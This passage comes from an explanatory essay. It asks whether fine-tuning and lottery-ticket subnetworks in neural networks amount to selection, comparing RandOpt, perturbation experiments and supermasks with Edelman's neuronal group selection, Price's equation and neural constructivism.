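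These favored places aren't necessary, however. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, chose a random 1% of the weights in small Qwen2.5 language models and applied reinforcement learning to those alone. They tried 20 random choices, which had almost no weights in common. Nearly all matched or beat training the whole model, so there was no sign of a single winning subnetwork. Performance fell sharply only when the trainable share was around 0.01% or less. The random subsets needed learning rates at least 100 times higher than full training, so each trained weight moved further.

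The kind of training data may be better evidence for selection than the number of changed weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model itself had written also left about 91% of the weights unchanged. A form of preference training that usually changes few weights left only about 7% unchanged when the text was unlike the model's own. Training seems to need only small changes when it reinforces what the model already does.

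### Random changes to pretrained weights

If pretrained models are already close to many specialized ones, random changes to their weights should sometimes produce a specialized model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models. None of 500 altered copies of the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) matched or beat the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 64% of the altered copies of the largest (32 billion) did. On Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that equals a target number, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest.

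About half of the copies would match or beat the original even if the noise were as likely to help as to harm, so these shares don't mean that most of the copies are experts. A better sign of experts is the share of copies with a clear improvement, such as five points, which also grew with model size. The copies that improved most on one task also tended to do worse on others, as expected of specialists.

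Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 altered copies of a model, scores them on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50 and has them vote on each answer. With the same training computation, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion weights. The comparison favors RandOpt because the models trained the standard way gave a single answer, and voting improved them too. On GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of RandOpt's accuracy came from fixing only the format of the answer, and 12.3 came from questions the original model had got wrong.

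Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. A language model gives every possible next word a score. They added a fixed random number to each word's score, made many versions with different random numbers, and selected and voted as before. These are their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems:

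| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 63.3% |
| Random changes to weights, 1,000 versions | 74.7% |
| Random changes to weights, 5,000 versions | 80.7% |
| Random changes to word scores, 1,000 versions | 81.3% |
| Voting among varied answers from the original model | 77.7% |

So most of the gain comes from producing varied answers and voting, although selection mattered more in weaker models. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, but RandOpt's success is no longer strong evidence for it. Their result does support a broader selection view, because a model that improves this much with its weights frozen could already produce many of the right answers.

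### A repertoire that earlier training built

Training can also create a repertoire, as Gan and Isola showed with a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Before training, slightly altered copies of the network behaved almost identically, and none came close to continuing a straight line correctly. After training on many kinds of curve, including lines, waves and sawtooth shapes, the altered copies continued the same starting points in many different ways, and some fit the line well. After training on lines alone, the network already predicted lines almost perfectly, so selecting among altered copies could add little. RandOpt scored near zero on language models that had not been pretrained.

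Fine-tuning can therefore select structures already present in the pretrained weights, even if pretraining built those structures. Because the starting weights were already trained, these results can't show that the useful structures were present in the original random weights.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, provide the most direct evidence that pretrained models contain such a repertoire. They froze each model and learned one list of numbers per layer, which they added to that layer's output for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. Since the added numbers are the same for every input, only the frozen model can distinguish one question from another.

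A small change to the weights can still create a new ability. In the four-weight network, raising a single weight from 2 to 6 makes the network output 3x for positive x, which no mask could do. Neither the number of weights that changed nor the distance they moved therefore shows whether training selected an ability or built it.

Gröger and colleagues tested such a case themselves by teaching models an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary table of word pairs, which no model could have known beforehand. The models learned these as well with constant additions as with LoRA. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the additions are about 40,000 numbers, or some 640,000 bits at 16 bits each, which is plenty of room for new facts. They propose testing the constant addition on inputs that were absent from training. If it also works on those, the model already had the ability, and if it works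 only on the training items, the model has memorized them. This test is sensible for a lookup table but less decisive for a skill, since a newly learned skill would also work on new inputs.

Reinforcement learning raises a harder version of the objection. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Although this looks like pure selection from what the model can already do, many rounds of it could lead to abilities that the pretrained model had almost no chance of showing. Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes eight answers. The chance that at least one is right is about 8%. If training on other problems raises its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to about 57%, and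 the model can now often learn from a problem it could rarely learn from before.

RandOpt selects only once, from copies close to the pretrained model. Its gains level off as the number of copies grows. Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may require searching further from the pretrained weights, where good solutions may again be rare.

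## Whether neuronal group selection is a fair comparison

In Edelman's theory, experience selects groups of neurons by strengthening some connections and weakening others. *Determination through Universals* (2013) quotes him as calling this "differential amplification of populations of synapses". SGD could therefore count as selection in his sense even if it changes every weight in the network, although a supermask looks more like selection because it leaves every surviving weight at its random value.

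### What would rule selection out

If any change in connection strength counts as selection, the idea of selection explains very little. *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) recounts that Francis Crick made this objection to Edelman's book in 1989. Crick accepted that strengthening a synapse could count as selection, but added that a theory of synaptic selection "would describe almost all theories of neural nets".

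Fernando and colleagues make the idea more precise with an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology. Suppose each item in a population has some property zᵢ, and its amount is multiplied by wᵢ over a period. The average property then changes by Δz̄, where

w̄ × Δz̄ = cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ × Δzᵢ).

The covariance term is positive when items with more of the property grow more, which is selection. The last term covers changes in the items themselves. Fernando and colleagues conclude that Edelman's theory is selectionist in this sense, because the groups that respond better gain strength. They don't consider it Darwinian, because neuronal groups don't produce copies that inherit their features.

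The four-weight network illustrates the two terms. Let the property be 1 for a neuron that responds to positive x and 0 for one that responds to negative x, and let the amount be the strength of the neuron's path to the output. Neurons A and B both start at strength 1, so the average property is 0.5. If the task is to return 3x for positive x and zero otherwise, training triples A's strength and reduces B's to zero. The average property rises to 1, w̄ is 1.5, and both sides of the equation equal 0.75. The last term is zero because neither neuron has changed what it responds to. Under Price's equation this is pure selection, even though a mask could not have tripled A's strength.

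The four-cluster problem gives the opposite result. The useful property is the share of a neuron's squared weights that lies in the plane containing the clusters. With 1,000 inputs, this share averages 0.2% in random neurons, and the best of 20 would have about 0.7%. Amplifying the best neuron could not raise the average above that figure, but a finished detector needs a share close to 100%, so nearly all of the improvement must come from the last term. Selection therefore fails as an explanation when the initial neurons lack the useful property and training has to create it.

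The answer also depends on whether the unit of selection is a group or a single weight. At the level of single weights, the same training makes some weights grow and others shrink, apart from those that change sign. Crick raised this problem with Edelman's own simulation of the brain's touch map. He said the change from a confused mass of connections to distinct groups was too extreme to be the selection of groups, though he accepted it as the selection of synapses.

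### Variety before experience

Edelman's theory starts from the observation that individual brains vary in their fine wiring far more than any engineered machine could tolerate. He argues that selection acts on this variety. Random networks also have plenty of variety. In the experiment with shuffled digits, a single random network contained usable subnetworks for 2,500 different tasks.

However, genes constrain the brain's primary repertoire, and cell death and correlated neural activity help shape it during development, whereas the initial weights of an artificial network are independent random draws. *Theory of Connectivity* makes the related argument that theories of the brain that begin with random wiring struggle to explain abilities infants show without apparent learning.

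Christopherson and colleagues try to bridge this gap by explicitly comparing strong lottery tickets with brains. They point out that a foal can walk within minutes of birth, although its genome is far too small to specify its neural connections one by one. They propose what they call a "highly speculative" hypothesis that evolution shapes the distribution from which brains develop, so that a newborn brain already contains many useful subnetworks. Learning after birth would then consist mostly of finding and activating them.

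They also tried a small version of this in software. They let the mean and spread of each random weight depend on the positions of the neurons it connects, and used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust that dependence. To score a distribution, they drew a network from it, searched briefly for a mask that recognizes handwritten digits, and measured the test loss. They describe the results as preliminary support for their hypothesis. But the evolved distribution contains information about the task, so networks drawn from it are more like pretrained models than like the random networks in most supermask experiments.

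The candidates also differ in what they do before selection. In Edelman's theory, neuronal groups respond differently to a stimulus from the outset, and these differences determine which groups gain strength. The near-codes that Bebchuk and Shavit found fit this description because a neuron with a near-code already responds partly to its clause. A typical supermask subnetwork has no such response until the mask isolates it.

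This contrast may be less sharp in a real brain. Edelman notes that most anatomical connections are not functionally active at any one time, and Christopherson and colleagues emphasize that brains use different parts for different things. A circuit in the brain might therefore operate without interference from most of its neighbors, which a subnetwork of a dense artificial network can't do.

### Different structures that do the same job

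Edelman used the term degeneracy for the existence of many different structures that can do the same job. Pruning experiments provide good evidence of something similar. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) compared tickets found in separate training runs from a single initialization. Every weight appeared in at least one ticket, but none appeared in all of them. When the researchers fixed part of the randomness in training, the tickets overlapped more than chance would predict, even across different tasks. The proofs based on subset sums also give reason to expect degeneracy, since quite different subsets of random numbers can come equally close to a target.

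Whitaker (2023), in *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles*, also writes that a sufficiently oversized network contains "vast numbers of equally capable subnetworks". He introduces his work by comparing it to the brain, describing the neuronal groups left by early pruning as the primary repertoire for later development. But his method takes subnetworks from an already trained network, so it doesn't test whether random weights can serve as a primary repertoire.

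Degeneracy means that many different structures can perform the same function, but those structures can still be rare. Fernando and colleagues give an example from chemistry. A chemist needs at least 10¹¹ random RNA sequences of 100 units to have an even chance of finding one particular kind of catalytic molecule. There are about 10⁶⁰ such sequences, so as many as 10⁴⁹ could be catalysts of that kind, yet finding one takes about 37 bits of information. Nobody has a comparable estimate for supermasks on large networks.

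In his 1987 book, Edelman expected degeneracy to decline as learning proceeds (quoted in Quartz and Sejnowski, 1997, *The neural basis of cognitive development*). The stability experiments are consistent with this, since early training in ResNet-20 narrowed the range of solutions that later training could reach.

Neuronal group selection and lottery tickets are less alike in how they handle damage. In a degenerate brain, other circuits can take over if one fails, which Christopherson and colleagues count among the advantages of having many useful subnetworks. They contrast this with large language models, many of which contain single weights whose deletion leaves the model unable to produce coherent text. Even if a random network contains many potential solutions, the trained network may not keep several of them as backups.

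### Value signals and gradients

In Edelman's theory, something must determine which connections grow stronger. To show how this could work without a teacher, he and his colleagues built a simulated creature called Darwin III, with a movable eye and a four-jointed arm. They gave it simple "values", such as a preference for seeing over not seeing. When light strongly stimulated the center of its retina, the simulation strengthened synapses that had recently been active. The eye learned to follow moving objects, although no one had programmed its movements. When they removed the value networks, its behavior no longer converged on anything useful.

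A value signal gives much less guidance than a gradient. Suppose one active neuron pushes the eye toward a light and another pushes it weakly away. The eye still gets closer, so a value signal would strengthen the recently active synapses of both neurons. If the movement fell short of the light, a gradient would immediately strengthen the first neuron's contribution and weaken the second's. A value system needs many varied attempts to separate helpful from harmful activity.

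Edelman stresses that amplification in Darwin III doesn't depend on "any measure of error supplied by an external observer or device". Image classifiers do depend on one, since their loss compares each answer with a human label. Language models learn to predict text without such labels, but training still computes an explicit error and uses it to correct each weight separately. Edge-popup uses the error to correct a score for each weight instead. It selects among unaltered weights, but the error guides its search in far more detail than Edelman's theory allows.

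Gradients aren't necessary, at least in small networks. *Finding Strong Lottery Ticket Networks with Genetic Algorithms* (2024) reports that a basic genetic algorithm can find strong tickets. Such an algorithm scores a population of masks and makes varied copies of the better ones, without calculating how each weight should change. Because the masks reproduce and pass on their features, this search is Darwinian in the strict sense that Fernando and colleagues say Edelman's theory isn't. The algorithm still needs an external measure of success.

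SGD can behave like differential amplification despite its detailed instructions. If a ReLU neuron has equal incoming and outgoing weights, its contribution to the output grows at a rate proportional to its size, as a population does. In the earlier example of two neurons that respond to the same inputs, both contributions grew twentyfold, so their relative sizes did not change. The contribution of a neuron that responded only to the wrong inputs would have shrunk.

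*Pruning as Evolution* (2026) turns this resemblance into a model of pruning. It treats groups of parameters as populations that compete for limited influence, and it draws on the mathematics of replicators, in which a population's share xᵢ changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄),

where fᵢ is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. In the model, a group's fitness reflects its contribution during training. Groups with low fitness can die out without a pruning schedule, under only mild pressure toward smaller weights. The paper compares training with evolution and cites Frankle and Carbin's tickets as part of its motivation. Replicator dynamics by themselves describe changes in the shares of existing types, while SGD can also change what a neuron responds to.

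### Groups or single connections

Edelman made the existence of neuronal groups the central prediction of his theory and said the theory should be discarded if that prediction failed. He allowed that single neurons might occasionally be units of selection, but argued that neighboring neurons in the cortex are too densely connected to act alone. One piece of evidence came from monkeys whose touch maps shifted after researchers cut a nerve. The new maps had sharp, continuous borders, whereas selection of single neurons should have produced a salt-and-pepper pattern. In cats, neighboring neurons in the visual cortex fired together in rhythms of about 40 cycles per second while a moving bar was in view.

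Supermasks depend on selecting much smaller units than neuronal groups. Edge-popup selects individual connections, and the proofs that need only random networks of modest size rely on removing single weights, which Malach and colleagues showed to be more powerful than removing whole neurons. These results therefore offer little support for the claim that selecting among whole groups would be enough.

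Edelman distinguished his theory from "connectionist models", his term for artificial networks that store information in individual connections. In his account, signals select populations of synapses within and between groups. Bebchuk and Shavit's codes are somewhat closer to this, since each involves several weights that work together. But a code can move from one neuron to another during training, and the network's performance depends on the whole collection of codes, so it's unclear which fixed group training would select.

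### Growth guided by activity

Neuroscience also has a counterpart to the construction view. Quartz and Sejnowski argue that neural activity helps build circuits by guiding the growth of axons and dendrites, the branches through which neurons send and receive signals. They call this view neural constructivism and contrast it with theories in which the brain overproduces connections and experience eliminates the useless ones.

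Part of Quartz and Sejnowski's evidence is the timing of synapse loss. An influential 1986 study of rhesus monkeys found that synapse density peaked two to four months after birth and then fell sharply. But a 1994 study with a larger sample from the prefrontal cortex found that the decline there didn't begin until puberty, so elimination could hardly explain the learning that takes place between infancy and puberty. They also cite a 25% increase in synapses after complex learning in adult animals, and think it unlikely that a brain would grow so much surplus tissue just in case some of it proved useful.

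Olaf Sporns, a colleague of Edelman's, replied in a commentary published with the article that this picture of selection was a caricature. He wrote that selectionists don't claim all variety comes first, because the brain keeps generating variants throughout life while experience amplifies some of them. Growth can therefore supply new material for selection. George Reeke, who had worked with Edelman on Darwin III, added that a synapse can't transmit signals until it exists, so activity can't guide it to the right place beforehand. He concluded that growth must be largely undirected and followed by pruning.

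Quartz and Sejnowski answered that "to select is to pick out from pre-existing alternatives", so building new structure under the guidance of experience is not selection. They accepted that growing fibers find their targets partly by chance and that the brain removes some failed connections. The remaining disagreement was over whether activity only permits growth or also directs it. Arnold Scheibel, another commentator, saw evidence for both processes. In some experiments, animals in stimulating environments had fewer synapses, but the remaining ones were larger and apparently more effective.

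Artificial networks can use either kind of growth. SET repeatedly removes weak connections and adds new ones at random, as Reeke's argument would suggest. RigL and edge-popup instead use gradients to choose which connections to add. Reeke's objection doesn't apply to them, because a computer can calculate how a missing connection would affect the loss before adding it. This makes gradient-based training more constructive than Reeke thought a brain could be.

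*Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* (de Vladar and Szathmáry, 2015) makes the boundary less clear. De Vladar and Szathmáry criticize Edelman's theory for relying on variation left over from development, a reading that Sporns had rejected, and propose that new synapses supply variants throughout life. In their model, many circuits search for a solution in parallel, and successful circuits overwrite the contents of unsuccessful ones. Learning also biases new variants toward improvement, which makes the search more efficient than mutation and selection alone. The model assumes that brain circuits can copy one another. If they can, selection could act on variants that learning had already helped to direct.

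### Reentry and consciousness

The ticket and supermask experiments don't test reentry, the continual two-way signaling between groups of neurons in different brain areas. Edelman said in his 2005 interview that developmental and experiential selection didn't cover the essential point without it. He distinguished reentry from feedback, which corrects errors, so the error signals that travel backward through a network during training don't count as reentry. Because his account of consciousness depends on reentry, finding a good subnetwork in a random network is not evidence for or against that account.
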